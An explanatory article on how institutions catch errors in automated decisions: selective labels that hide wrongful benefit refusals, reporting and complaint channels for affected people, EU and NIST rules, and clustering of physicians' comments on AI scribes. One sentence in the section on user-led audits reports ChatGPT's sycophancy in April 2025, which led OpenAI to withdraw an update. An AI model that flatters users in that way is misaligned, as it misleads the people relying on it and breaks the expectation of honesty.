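# Feedback from affected people and displays of model uncertainty in automated decisions

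## Automated decisions and the people around them

An automated decision is a decision about a person that a model makes alone, or that a human makes after seeing the model's output. The model may be statistical, fitted to past cases by machine learning, or it may be a fixed set of rules written by people. It takes in data about a person and returns a score, a category or a recommendation. Welfare offices use such models to decide who receives a benefit, banks to decide who gets a loan, health services to ration care, and online platforms to take down posts. Some writers define the term more narrowly. *Potential Harms and Mitigation Practices for Automated Decision-making and Generative AI* (Ezzell, 2025), for example, limits it to systems that work without direct human involvement. The broader definition suits this subject better because many of the systems people complain about involve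 a human, and much of the argument is over what that human can change.

An institution that uses a model in its decisions has three broad ways to catch the model's mistakes. It can let affected people report harm and contest decisions, give them some power over the decisions themselves, or show the person who makes the final decision how uncertain the model is. Each method gives information or power to people who would otherwise lack it.

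### From data to action

*Challenging the Human-in-the-loop in Algorithmic Decision-making* (Tschiatschek, Stamboliev and colleagues, 2024) describes each step of a decision at a public employment service. A job-seeker's file holds features such as age, gender and care duties. An algorithm uses these to predict, for instance, the probability that the person will find work within three months. The prediction leads to a recommendation, such as whether to pay for a training course. A member of staff reviews the recommendation and chooses the action the service takes. That action and the rest of the person's circumstances together produce an outcome. Facts missing from the file, which is never complete, also affect what happens to the job-seeker. The member of staff may act on them too, either deliberately, because she knows something the algorithm had no access to, or unconsciously, out of prejudice.

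A system usually turns a prediction, such as a probability of 0.4, into a recommendation by comparing it with a threshold. Someone has to pick the score below which the service refuses. The data cannot determine that choice, because it depends on how bad a wrongful refusal is compared with a wrongful payment.

*Evaluating Actionability in Explainable AI* (2026) distinguishes between outputs, decisions and outcomes, which are easy to confuse. In its example, a system recommends a 30 mg dose of penicillin (the output), the doctor prescribes 50 mg (the decision), and the patient's pain eases (the outcome). A person can still make a bad decision after receiving a very accurate output, and even sound decisions can turn out badly.

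A hypothetical benefits office receives 20,000 applications a year. A model scores how likely each applicant is to be eligible and refuses the 2,000 who fall below the office's threshold. Of those, 300 are in fact eligible. So 15% of the refusals are wrong, but only 1.5% of all applications end in a wrongful refusal, and the office could truthfully publish either figure. The other 18,000 applicants receive the benefit. Some of those payments are presumably mistakes too, but the example leaves them out. In the simplest arrangement, the model's refusal goes straight into a letter. In another, a caseworker sees the refusal first and can overrule it.

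If the office lowers its threshold, it will pay some of the 300 people who were wrongly refused, but also some of the 1,700 who were correctly refused. Whether that is a good trade depends on how well the model's scores separate the two groups, which the office cannot work out from the totals.

### Who stands where

Four parties matter most. The developer builds the model. The institution runs the system and answers for its decisions. The decision-maker, if there is one, is the human who sees the output and decides the case. The affected person bears the consequences.

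*Interpretable to Whom?* (2018) divides the people around a decision more finely, into six roles. These include data-subjects, whose records trained the model, and examiners, who audit or investigate it. It also separates the operator, who provides the inputs and receives the output, from the executor, who makes the decision. *Solving the Black Box Problem* (2019) applies these roles to a bank's loan-risk system. Bank employees are operators, executors or both, and the data-subjects include earlier applicants whose repayment histories the model learned from. A decision about one applicant may therefore depend on how other people repaid their loans.

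The person affected by an automated decision often does not use the system. *Information That Matters* (2024), a study of what people want to know about algorithmic decisions, defines a decision subject as someone who is affected by a decision and might want to contest or change it, but who does not necessarily use the system. Software makers usually collect complaints from users, through channels such as ratings and bug reports, and in a benefits office the user is the caseworker rather than the claimant.

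Tschiatschek and colleagues distinguish two groups within an institution. Strategic decision-makers, such as politicians or regulators, choose the algorithm and its aims, while practical decision-makers oversee individual cases. They point out that if staff can do whatever they like with the recommendations, the people who chose the algorithm have no control over what it achieves. Even with a cap on how many recommendations staff may alter, an institution can still choose the wrong algorithm if it ignores how staff will use the changes they are allowed.

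Australia, by contrast, took away assessors' freedom to override an algorithm in its Support at Home programme, which funds care for older people in their own homes. An assessor interviews the applicant and enters the answers into the Integrated Assessment Tool. A rules-based algorithm, as the Australian National Audit Office describes it, then assigns the person to one of eight funding levels, the highest worth more than seven times the lowest. Since 1 November 2025 assessors have had no power to change the result. Senator David Pocock asked health officials what the assessors were then for, as The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for* reported. In October 2026 the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who oversees federal administration, called for a change in the law to restore the override, according to Orange City Life's *Watchdog urges human touch to veto aged care decisions*. A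 qualified human takes part in every assessment, but in the terms above she is an operator, and nobody is the decision-maker.

The British welfare department is testing a milder form of automation. Its model selects Universal Credit claims for review, and staff decide what happens to each claim, IBTimes UK reported in *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews*. A review is still an intrusion for the claimant, and the Administrative Fairness Lab, a research group, found that only 21% of reviews identify a payment error.

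### Why the errors stay hidden

If the benefits office pays someone who was not eligible, the payment leaves a record, and an auditor may find the mistake the next year. But when the office refuses someone who was eligible, it closes the file, and no later information is added that would contradict the refusal.

Machine-learning researchers call this the problem of selective labels. The "label" is the true answer for a case, and past decisions determine which true answers anyone gets to see. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) describes it as a pervasive form of selection bias and argues that the standard statistical corrections often cannot deal with it. Let A = 1 if the institution accepts an applicant and A = 0 if it refuses, and let Y = 1 if the applicant is in fact eligible and Y = 0 if not. The institution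 observes Y only where A = 1. To judge its refusals, it would need P(Y = 1 | A = 0), the share of refused people who were eligible. In the invented office that share is 300/2,000, or 0.15, and it appears nowhere in the office's records. An audit of payments would give the same result whether the model had wrongly refused nobody, 300 people or all 2,000.

Medical researchers have long studied a closely related problem called verification bias. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) explains that estimates of a diagnosis's accuracy can be wrong when only some patients receive the definitive test. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) also lists published examples from child welfare, hiring, credit and content moderation. At a child-maltreatment hotline, for example, the outcome is known only if a call worker screens the case in. *Leveraging Expert Consistency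 to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) simulated that situation and found that every method that learned from outcomes performed worse when the training data lacked the outcomes of screened-out cases.

*Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) distinguishes missing labels that exist but are unobserved from those that never come into existence. This difference matters a good deal for what affected people can do about an error. A person is either eligible for a benefit or not, whether or not the office checks. Its staff could properly check 100 random refusals and expect to find about 15 mistakes, and a refused applicant can produce payslips. When a bank refuses a loan, there is no repayment to observe, so the applicant can show that the bank had her income wrong but not that she would have repaid the loan.

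Hidden errors can also cause more errors if they aren't corrected. If the office retrains its model on old files and counts every refusal as a case of ineligibility, the model will learn from incorrect labels for the 300 people who were wrongly refused. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* also warns that checking for unequal treatment only among accepted people will miss any disparity among those turned away.

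An institution can check its refusals for errors, as the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) does for SNAP, the national food-assistance programme. USDA's *SNAP Efficiency and Effectiveness Measures* describes a payment error rate for households that receive benefits and a separate case and procedural error rate for households that a state denied, terminated or suspended. Both are needed because a state that refused every applicant would have a payment error rate of zero, as the anti-hunger group FRAC (2026) points out. For fiscal year 2024, the payment error rate was 10.93%. The case and procedural error rate, in USDA's *Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program* (2025), was 43.81%, with states ranging from 7.07% in South Dakota to 82.30% in Georgia.

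The error rate is a share of denials, terminations and suspensions, not of eligible people, so a rate above 50% does not mean, as FRAC claims, that a state wrongly turned away more than half of its eligible applicants and participants. USDA also counts a case as an error if the notice was unclear or late, or if staff skipped a step, even where the refusal itself was right. The share of refusals that were wrong in substance could therefore be well below 43.81%. But the rate can also miss wrongful refusals, because, as FRAC notes, an applicant who never gets through to a caseworker for the required interview is recorded as properly denied. CLASP (2023), an anti-poverty policy group, adds that USDA does not calculate how much money the wrongly refused households lost.

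States have a much stronger incentive to reduce payment errors, which are easy to see, than wrongful denials. From 2027, the share of SNAP benefits that a state must fund will depend on its payment error rate, while in 2018 Congress abolished the bonuses for good performance, including low rates of wrongful denial. States are now spending millions of dollars on untested AI systems to scan applications for payment mistakes, according to Marketplace's *States are betting on AI to catch SNAP errors* (2026). None of that money goes towards finding people who were wrongly denied benefits.

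Institutions sometimes don't know how many people an error has affected. When processing delays in New Zealand led to wrongful suspensions of benefits, the ministry could not say how many people had lost money or for how long, because that information was in individual client files, the Otago Daily Times reported in *Another bungle over benefits*.

The affected person has the opposite problem. She knows her income, that the money did not come, and what she went without, but not the score, the threshold, or quite possibly even that a model was involved. In the Ada Lovelace Institute's *How do people feel about AI?* (2025), a survey of 3,513 UK residents in late 2024, only 18% had heard of AI being used to assess eligibility for welfare benefits. O'Sullivan (2026) argues in *How Algorithmic Systems Automate Inequality* that a rejected job applicant or a flagged claimant rarely sees the score,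 which makes the result nearly impossible to challenge. The affected person also cannot see the other 299 cases, so a systematic fault looks like bad luck to her. This may partly explain an observation by Abercrombie, Benbouzid and colleagues (2024) in *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms* that the public often fails to report harms. They add that developers and institutions have little incentive to disclose the harms themselves.

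### What each mechanism is for

Institutions can learn how their decisions turned out from the reports and appeals of affected people. People file a report to describe a bad experience with the system, and an appeal to have one particular decision reviewed. If one of the 300 appeals and wins, the office corrects her case. If forty send in reports and most turn out to have, say, irregular earnings, the office learns something about its model that it could not have learned from a payment audit. Both reports and appeals depend on people realising that something went wrong and thinking it worth the trouble to say so.

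Giving affected people authority addresses a shortage of power. An office may know perfectly well that it refuses 300 eligible people a year and leave the threshold where it is, because wrongful payments cost it money and wrongful refusals cost somebody else. More reports will not change that. A panel of claimants with a veto over the threshold might. Decision authority in this sense means the power to make a decision, veto it or set the rule for it, and consultation does not count. (The override that the Ombudsman wants for Australian assessors is authority too, but it would belong to staff, not to the older people whose funding is at stake.)

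Displays of uncertainty can help a caseworker catch a model's mistakes before the decision letter goes out. Suppose 300 of a model's 2,000 refusals are wrong. If the screen shows only the word "refuse", the caseworker can't tell from it which ones to recheck. Now suppose the screen marks 500 refusals as doubtful, and these include 200 of the mistakes. A caseworker who rechecks the marked files will find a mistake in two out of every five, compared with about three in twenty if she picked from all the refusals at random. She would still miss the 100 mistakes among the 1,500 unmarked refusals. The benefit also depends on whether the stated uncertainty is accurate. Researchers test this by measuring calibration, which is whether cases given a 70% probability turn out that way about 70% of the time. A model trained on records that lack outcomes for refused people may be confident in cases where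 it is wrong.

### Four kinds of result

Studies of these mechanisms measure different things, and a good result on one of them says little about the rest.

Some studies measure how people feel about a process. In the Ada Lovelace Institute survey, 65% of respondents said that procedures for appealing AI decisions would make them more comfortable with AI. But a benefits office could raise satisfaction by printing an appeals address on every letter and still refuse the same people.

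Others measure how decision-makers rely on the model. Over-reliance means accepting its output when it is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting its output when it is right. Tschiatschek and colleagues cite an experiment in which explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendations whether or not they were correct. A change in reliance can look like progress even when decisions get worse. Suppose a new display prompts caseworkers to overrule 400 of the 2,000 refusals, but they choose which ones no better than chance. On average, they will pay 60 eligible people and 340 ineligible ones, raising the number of wrong decisions in those 2,000 cases from 300 to 580. A researcher who counted only overrides would report that the caseworkers had become more independent and miss the increase in errors.

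Measuring whether decisions are correct is a separate task that requires a source of truth outside the system, such as a full recheck of a random sample of refusals. Nobody has yet supplied such a source in Australia. According to Social Mag's *Aide à domicile*, the Ombudsman's investigation found weaknesses in the design, oversight and legal basis of the aged-care algorithm but did not measure its clinical accuracy.

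What happens to people after a decision also matters. According to Hindustan Times' *Australia’s aged care algorithm is under fire. At last, someone’s listening*, the ideal way to build a care assessment tool is to assess many people, see what care they need, and then check whether the services they received led to good results. There is no public evidence that anyone did this for the Australian tool, whose scoring rests on experts' estimates of need. Correct decisions don't guarantee good outcomes in a benefits office either. If the model wrongly refuses an applicant in January and she wins her appeal in October, the office's statistics for the year count her case as a correct decision, even though she may have lost her flat while she waited.

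## Setting up a channel for affected people to report harm

A claimant who thinks the benefits office wrongly refused her can already phone the office, write to a newspaper or post about it online. But nobody collects her account together with those of other people the same model refused. In a position paper, *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026) argue for a way to do this, which they call aggregated individual reporting, and set out the design choices. They know of no public channel of this kind in mainstream use for AI systems, so much of the evidence on what one could find comes from other fields.

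### The reporting framework

The framework has three components: people report specific experiences with one system, whoever runs the channel combines the reports over time to learn how that system behaves, and certain results in the combined reports lead to action.

The US Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System has all three. One report of heart inflammation after a vaccination proves very little, because some people get heart inflammation anyway. If reports of it for one vaccine exceed the normal rate, federal health agencies investigate. The benefits office could similarly read reports about its model's refusals every month and commit in advance to rechecking every similar refusal once ten reports point to the same cause. Ten is an arbitrary number, but without some commitment like it, the office might collect reports and never act on them.

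Dai and colleagues distinguish such a channel from several things that already exist, including incident databases, which collect news events involving any AI system. One entry they mention concerns police in New Orleans who used banned facial-recognition software. It describes what the police did with the software, and a thousand such entries about different systems would not amount to an evaluation of any one of them. News outlets also do not usually report that one claimant was refused.

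In a bug bounty, a company pays outsiders to find flaws, then typically fixes each one separately without looking for patterns across them.

Analysis of chat logs comes closer. Anthropic's Clio system groups conversations with its model Claude by similarity and has Claude label the groups, partly to find uses nobody anticipated. But a log covers everything people typed, whether or not anything went wrong, and it ends when the user closes the window. If someone follows bad medical advice and falls ill, the log contains the advice but probably not the illness. A claimant refused by letter has no chat log at all. Dai and colleagues regard all these methods as complements to reporting, which seems right because each collects something the others don't.

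### What affected people notice

The argument for a reporting channel is that affected people know things that experts and records miss. Hospitals have tested this claim more carefully than anyone has for algorithms. *Against the silence*, a paper on a survey of hospital patients, points out that patients are the only people present at every treatment and consultation.

Physicians in Massachusetts reviewed the medical records of 998 adults who had been in hospital in 2003, along with interviews held after the patients went home. They looked in each source for adverse events, meaning injuries caused by the care itself. The interviews revealed at least one adverse event in 23% of patients, and the records in 11%. The records contained 11 serious, preventable events, and the interviews revealed another 21 that the records did not document. In nine of those 21, the symptoms began after the patient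 had left hospital, when staff had little chance to record them, but the other 12 events happened before discharge.

Interviews and records agreed poorly on which patients had suffered an event, with a kappa of 0.20 (0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement). Calculating roughly from those figures, only about 5% of patients had an event according to both sources, so interviews missed around half of the patients whose records showed one. Asking people can therefore add to what file checks find, but it is a poor replacement for them.

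Patients can also be mistaken about what happened to them. AHRQ, the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, summarises a survey of more than 2,000 patients discharged from Massachusetts hospitals, in which physician reviewers accepted over 70% of the reported events as real adverse events. An institution that opens a channel should expect a fair number of mistaken reports. Reporting rates also vary a lot between studies. AHRQ's *What can hospitalized patients tell us about adverse events?* (2011) describes a smaller study by Weingart and colleagues in which only 8% of 228 inpatients reported an adverse event.

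The Massachusetts researchers interviewed a random sample, whereas most reporting channels wait for people to come forward. Those who come forward may not be representative of those who were harmed. *Consumer perceptions of safety in hospitals* notes that elderly patients have the highest risk of adverse events and are the least likely to complain. The hospital evidence therefore supports interviewing a sample of people more strongly than it supports providing a form and waiting for reports.

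For algorithms, the nearest equivalent is the user-led audit, in which ordinary users look for harmful behaviour in a system. Dai and colleagues review several. Shen and colleagues coined the term "everyday algorithm auditing" for cases where someone posts a suspicious result on social media and other users confirm it. These users bring cultural background and knowledge of the setting that a central testing team may lack. Lam, DeVos and their colleagues found that users' feedback clusters around shared problems, some of them previously unknown, but that users also disagree about what counts as a problem. Participants in the DeVos study were often unsure whether they had seen a harm when they didn't know how the system had treated other people.

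This evidence is suggestive, but most of the studies were small case studies, and Shen and colleagues relied on cases that were already famous. Social media is a poor channel for reporting faults that aren't entertaining. A fault that affects only claimants with irregular earnings will not spread there the way ChatGPT's sycophancy did in April 2025, which affected so many people, and made for such funny screenshots, that OpenAI noticed and withdrew the update.

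A larger project avoided the problem by collecting data directly. In 2020 and 2021, the Mozilla Foundation used a browser extension to gather reports about videos that people regretted watching on YouTube. It found that YouTube's own recommendations accounted for a disproportionate share of these videos. It also found that non-English speakers fared worst, which no single viewer could have discovered. As Dai and colleagues describe them, none of these audits had a second source on the same cases, as the Massachusetts physicians did, to show how much the users had added.

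### Foreseeing harms before launch

An institution would need reports less if it could list the harms in advance, and researchers have tried to get such lists from crowds. *Crowdsourcing Impacts* (Barnett and Diakopoulos, 2022) used ratings of 745 algorithms that US government bodies use. For each algorithm, up to five paid online workers rated how far they agreed that it could have negative impacts on society and explained why. The researchers kept the 2,560 explanations that gave a real reason. These covered areas of society that an algorithm might affect and concerns such as privacy and bias. On average, each extra worker added new topics, but fewer as the number of workers grew.

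*AHA!* (Buçinca, Pham and colleagues, 2023) gives people more structure. The method starts with a short description of a planned system, such as one that screens job applicants. A language model lists the people the system might affect, including indirect ones such as an applicant's family. The method then pairs each of these people with each kind of error and turns every pair into an unfinished story told in the second person. For example, you are a qualified applicant, but the system has judged you unqualified. Crowd workers and the language model GPT-3 finish the stories by describing the harm.

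Across five scenarios, 98 crowd workers and GPT-3 came up with 4,113 examples of possible harms. The two sources produced similar numbers of unique harms, but the types differed significantly, so combining them gave more variety than either alone. Nine responsible AI professionals reviewed the results and found harms they thought they would have missed. They also pointed out that the method replaces the work of imagining harms with the work of reviewing a very long list.

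Both studies measured how many harms people could imagine and how varied those harms were. They did not measure how many of the harms later occurred, which would have been impossible for the five hypothetical scenarios. People in a workshop at the benefits office would surely foresee that a wrongly refused applicant might fall behind on her rent. But they would probably not foresee that the model treats two wage payments in one calendar month as a doubled income, because that depends on how the office stores its data. Foresight is most useful to the channel for choosing the categories on the form.

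### Who may report, and how they find out

The broadest choice is who counts as affected. Dai and colleagues list three options: users only, users and the people close to them, or users and non-users whom the system affects. Oregon's *User Feedback* (2026), guidance for the state's own AI systems, calls for letting "users of all types", both employees and the public, give feedback. That works for a chatbot on a government website, but a benefits applicant would never see a feedback button in a caseworker's software.

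The office should therefore accept reports from applicants, and it has good reason to accept them from relatives and advisers too. A daughter may notice before her father does that his payments have stopped, and she may be more willing to complain. A welfare adviser with thirty clients can see a pattern that no individual client could. But several people may then report the same refusal, so the office needs a way to match reports to cases before it counts them.

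People also have to know that there is something to report. Since 2 August 2026, EU rules have required chatbots and similar systems to tell users that they are dealing with AI (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026). That rule doesn't help an applicant who receives a decision by letter, because the applicant isn't interacting with the system. The office can state in every refusal letter that a model scored the application and give the address of the channel in the same paragraph. It should also accept reports from people who know only what was decided, since staff can look up whether a model was involved.

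### When to ask

Oregon advises asking for feedback right after the system shows its output, prominently enough to get a reasonably high response rate. For a refusal, that means asking in the letter. At that point the applicant can say that the office has her income wrong, but she can't yet say how the refusal will affect her. In the Massachusetts interviews, nine of the 21 extra events involved symptoms that appeared only after the patient went home. But the researchers reached patients six to twelve months after discharge and worried that by then many had forgotten what happened. A sensible compromise might be to ask in the letter and again about three months later.

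The office could also telephone a random sample of refused applicants, as the hospitals did with patients. Some people it had wrongly refused wouldn't realise it or be able to prove it, but the office would get a rough error rate, which it can't get from volunteered reports, however many it receives. Sampling would still miss people who don't answer the phone. *Adverse events during hospitalization* reports a survey in which one patient in four described an adverse event, and concludes that the true figure was probably higher because many older patients had not responded.

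### Fixed categories and free text

Oregon sets out the minimum that a feedback form should contain. A user gives a thumbs up or a thumbs down. After a thumbs down, she picks a category (wrong, incomplete, unsafe, unclear or other) and may describe the problem in her own words, attach screenshots or files, and leave an email address.

Categories take little work to analyse, because a computer can count them and the office can compare this month's count with last month's. But a list can only contain the problems that its writer thought of. If forty applicants with irregular earnings used Oregon's form, most would presumably tick "wrong", and the office would learn only that they disagreed with a refusal. The useful information is in sentences like "I'm paid by the shift and two lots of wages came in March". An "other" option lets people report problems that aren't on the list, but a count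 of "other" is almost meaningless unless someone reads the accompanying text.

The list can also narrow what people think feedback is for. Cooper and Zafiroglu (2024), in *Constraining Participation*, surveyed 526 ChatGPT users in May 2023 and analysed the feedback features available at the time. These were thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, a text box, and checkboxes based on whether an answer was helpful, honest and harmless. They concluded that the design encourages quick, frequent comments by individuals on the model's performance and discourages discussion or input from groups. Users could easily flag a bad answer, but had no obvious box to tick if they objected to using a chatbot for a whole purpose, such as counselling. Oregon's categories have a similar slant, because all the named ones describe faults in an output rather than its consequences.

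The usual objection to free text is that somebody has to read it, which becomes a bigger problem as the number of reports grows. If each of the 2,000 refused applicants sent in a report that took five minutes to read and sort, the office would need about 167 hours, or a little over four weeks of one person's time. A body that decides 20,000 applications a year can manage that, but a company with hundreds of millions of users can't do it by hand, which is probably part of why chatbots have thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Free text also favours people who write easily, though the office can reduce that by taking reports over the phone.

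A form for the benefits office might look like this:

- What happened? (Free text, in any language, or by phone or at the counter.)
- What has happened to you since the decision? (Free text.)
- Are you reporting for yourself, a relative or friend, or a client?
- If you know what went wrong, which of these was it? (Wrong facts about you; missing facts; a document you couldn't supply; a letter you couldn't understand; something else; don't know.)
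- What is the reference number on the letter? (Optional.)
- Do you have payslips, letters or photos to attach? (Optional.)
- How can we reply? (Optional: a phone number, an email address, or a code for checking replies without giving a name.)

The open questions come first because a person who has just ticked "missing facts" may then write only about missing facts. This is a guess, which the office could test by reversing the order for half the applicants. The form includes the second question because staff can find a wrong income figure in the file but not an eviction. Applicants don't have to work out what went wrong in the model. The top of the form should state plainly that a report is not an appeal and does not pause the deadline for one, since an applicant who confuses the two could lose her right to have the decision changed.

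### Who runs the channel

Dai and colleagues distinguish three kinds of administrator. A first-party administrator is the organisation that operates the system, such as OpenAI for ChatGPT. A second-party administrator is an organisation that uses someone else's system, such as a hospital that collects its clinicians' comments on an AI scribe it bought. A third-party administrator is an outsider, such as a regulator or a charity. The benefits office would be a first party if it had built its model and a second party if it had bought it.

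The first party has the most information and the most power to act on it. It can check a report against the case file, see whether the problem began with a recent update, and change the model. But it can also define the channel so narrowly that it excludes awkward reports, or read the reports and do nothing. A second party can't alter the product, but it can change its own rules for using it and put pressure on the supplier.

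A third party, by contrast, can go to the press or to court, and claimants who distrust the office may talk to it more freely. But it knows little beyond what people tell it. If a claimants' charity receives forty reports from people with irregular earnings, it can't tell whether that is a lot, because it doesn't know how many such people applied. Funding is also a problem. Dai and colleagues note that foundations fund many outside audits and that many of the auditors shut down. One example they give is UberCheats, a browser extension that had won praise.

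One way around this would be for an outside body to collect the reports and for the office to give it counts of applications and refusals by type. The office would have to agree to this, or the law would have to require it.

### Protecting and answering the people who report

A refused applicant may well apply again, so she has reason to worry that a complaint will annoy the people who decide her next claim. She may also fear that it will lead the office to look more closely at her affairs. The office can keep reports away from the staff who handle her claim and promise not to use them in fraud checks. It can also let her report anonymously, but then nobody can check her account against her file or ask her what she meant.

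The European Commission has partly solved this problem. In November 2025, it opened a channel for employees, contractors and other insiders at AI developers (Pingen, 2026, *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*). Insiders can stay anonymous and still follow the progress of their report and answer questions through a secure inbox. The reply code on the draft form borrows this idea. However, insiders who used the channel in its first months had no protection under the AI Act against retaliation by their employers, because that protection began only in August 2026 (Digital Watch, *EU unveils AI whistleblower tool*).

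People who report harm will also want to know what came of it. Oregon's proposed test is whether a system's owner can promise that "a human will actually see it, and repeated issues will change the system". An institution can answer every report and may still miss a fault that many of them describe. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau passes consumers' complaints to the banks concerned, which must respond, so each person gets an answer. Yet Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement or legislation that resulted from patterns in the complaints, even though academics have found worrying patterns in the same data.

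### What official bodies expect

Measure 3.3 of the AI Risk Management Framework, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), calls for processes through which end users and "impacted communities" can report problems and appeal outcomes, and for organisations to build the results into their evaluation of the system. This is broader than Oregon's guidance because it includes people who never use the system. NIST's suggested actions include measuring how many people take part and how many know that they can. Without those figures, an office that receives no reports can't tell whether the model is working well or people don't know about the channel.

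NIST also suggests comparing feedback from users and communities with internal measures of performance. This suits the benefits office particularly well because its payment audits cannot detect wrongful refusals. NIST recommends recording who receives a concern and whether that person has authority to modify, limit or stop the system. All of this is advice, and it may change because NIST's *Manage* page carries a notice that the framework is under revision.

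Article 85 of the EU's AI Act goes further and gives people a right to complain to a public authority. According to the European Commission's *Recital 170*, part of the Act's official preamble, anyone with grounds to think that someone has infringed the Act may complain to a market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces it. The complainant needn't work for the company or use the system. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, lists affected individuals, consumers and public interest organisations among those who may use the Commission's own complaint tool.

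The right to complain under Article 85 of the EU AI Act covers only alleged breaches of the Act, and a model can refuse an eligible person without breaching it. According to the law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded*, authorities take complaints into account in their supervision. That doesn't amount to a duty to correct the complainant's case. In Dai and colleagues' terms, Article 85 creates a third-party channel for suspected violations, but many of the harms a benefits office would want to hear about are mistakes rather than violations.

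Where a complaint goes depends on the system. The Commission's AI Office handles complaints about systems whose provider also made the underlying general-purpose model, and about systems inside very large platforms and search engines, according to PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems*. People who complain to the AI Office must give their names and contact details, unlike insiders who use the whistleblower tool. Complaints about most other systems, normally including a benefits office's scoring model, must go to the person's national authority. Member states had until 2 August 2025 to designate one, but the April 2026 version of the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act* listed national contact points for only 8 of the 27 countries, three of them still provisional.

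## Reading free-text reports and finding patterns

Suppose the benefits office has received reports from 80 applicants it refused. Most describe a problem with the decision, one praises the receptionist, and a few are about the car park. At five minutes each, a member of staff could read them all in a day, but she might remember the angriest report better than the most common problem. To reach a finding that a colleague could check, she needs to set aside the irrelevant reports, group the rest by what they describe, and label the groups. She then needs to reread a sample to see whether the labels fit, and look for evidence outside the reports.

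Dai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes*, applied most of these steps to real comments at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF). An AI scribe is software that listens to a medical appointment and drafts the clinical note. Outpatient physicians could opt in to a scribe from the company Abridge and type comments in the app about any note it drafted. Between June 2024 and October 2025, 470 physicians used it in 50,123 encounters. Only 55 of them left written comments, 467 in all, or fewer than one per hundred encounters. The patients whose records might be wrong took no part, so the study is closer to asking caseworkers about the benefits model than to asking claimants.

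### Removing, grouping and labelling comments

The researchers used Sentence-BERT, a program that turns each comment into a list of numbers called an embedding. Comments with similar meanings get similar lists. A second program, BERTopic, groups comments with similar lists into clusters. "Wrong dose" and "it wrote 50 mg and I said 15" can therefore be in the same cluster even though they share no words. BERTopic labels comments that don't fit any cluster as noise.

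On the first run, the program treated 148 of the 467 comments as noise, though they plainly included safety problems. It also produced clusters of praise and of fragments such as "Hi" and "Also". The researchers looked through the clusters, removed 77 comments as irrelevant to safety and ran the programs again on the other 390. The new clusters separated types of error more clearly.

Removing whole clusters is quick, but it can discard useful comments. One of the discarded clusters was mostly praise, but it also contained comments about transcription problems when an interpreter was present. When the researchers asked the language model GPT-4o to summarise all the comments, trouble with interpreters was one of its ten themes. That theme was missing from GPT-4o's summary of the comments left after filtering. A reporting channel ought to find faults that mainly affect patients who need an interpreter,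 so somebody should read the discarded comments too, at least when there are as few as the 77 here.

The remaining comments fell into eight clusters:

| What the comments were about | Comments | Share of 390 |
|---|---|---|
| Medication names, doses and instructions | 72 | 18.5% |
| Details specific to sleep medicine | 67 | 17.2% |
| Wording, misspelt names and references to patients | 61 | 15.6% |
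| Missing parts of discussions, such as the risks of surgery | 59 | 15.1% |
| Statements or past illnesses attributed to the wrong person | 37 | 9.5% |
| Formatting and organisation | 34 | 8.7% |
| Missing or misplaced information in the assessment and plan | 32 | 8.2% |
| Errors in both the patient's history and the plan | 28 | 7.2% |

About a quarter of these comments concern wording or formatting, so even the second run did not isolate the safety problems.

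The researchers and GPT-4o each labelled the clusters. Their labels mostly agree, but for the medication cluster GPT-4o's label lists invented details among the errors, while the researchers' label lists only misspelt names and wrong plans or doses. The labels for the cluster about missing discussions differ in the same way. An invented drug is a much more serious error than a misspelt one, and only rereading the comments would show which label is better.

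GPT-4o also summarised the comments without clustering. Its summary of all 467 was less orderly, but its summary of the filtered 390 closely matched the clusters. The benefits office could handle 80 reports without any of this software, but for 8,000 it could have a language model draft the labels and staff check them.

The UCSF researchers compared the comments with 428 free-text responses to a separate survey of 279 physicians, most of whom used other companies' scribes. Two people coded every response independently, and a third helped settle disagreements. The complaints were similar, including invented diagnoses, wrong immunisation records and confusion about who was speaking when several people attended. But some physicians also said that the scribe saved them from mistakes they would have made while typing and listening at once, a benefit that a channel collecting only complaints would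 miss.

### Sixty-seven comments about sleep

The second-largest cluster, on sleep medicine, seems to come largely from one sleep specialist who left many comments. Many of the cluster's comments are about missing symptoms or the sleep centre's phone number. The scribe may make more mistakes in sleep medicine than in other fields, or it may make them at the same rate everywhere and this specialist reported more of them. As Dai and colleagues acknowledge, the comments show only that the problems exist.

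The researchers tried to limit the influence of heavy commenters. Five physicians had each written more than ten of the 390 comments, and for each of them the researchers kept only the ten comments closest to that person's average. This left 101 comments, which implies that these five had written about 340 of the 390. A sleep cluster still appeared, now with 13 comments. This is expected because a sleep specialist's ten most typical comments will be about sleep.

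Counting people as well as comments is a simpler safeguard. If the table above also listed the number of physicians behind each cluster, a reader could see which problems several people had noticed independently. The benefits office would need to count cases too, because one welfare adviser may report thirty clients' refusals. The hospital would have to check notes from other sleep specialists, including notes that nobody complained about, to find out whether the scribe performs poorly in sleep medicine.

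### Auditing notes that nobody complained about

Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) carried out an audit of that kind in *One note in three*, though not at UCSF. They ran 142 simulated or scripted consultations through three commercial scribes and obtained 565 notes. A language model, Claude Opus 5, searched every note twelve times and flagged 13,678 possible errors, rating 5,898 of them important enough to review. Two models from different developers then tried to refute each of those, and a third settled their disagreements. This left 618 errors, with at least one in 31.3% of the notes.

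That percentage depends heavily on the instructions the researchers gave the reviewing models. In a sample of 115 notes, a model told to reject any error it could defensibly dispute found errors in 27.8% of the notes. When told to keep anything a reasonable reviewer would want corrected, the same model found errors in 96.5% of the same notes. The other developer's model found errors in 54.8% of them under the first, stricter instruction. Fox and colleagues do not claim that any of these figures is the true error rate, and they argue that nobody can interpret such a rate without knowing the standard used to identify errors.

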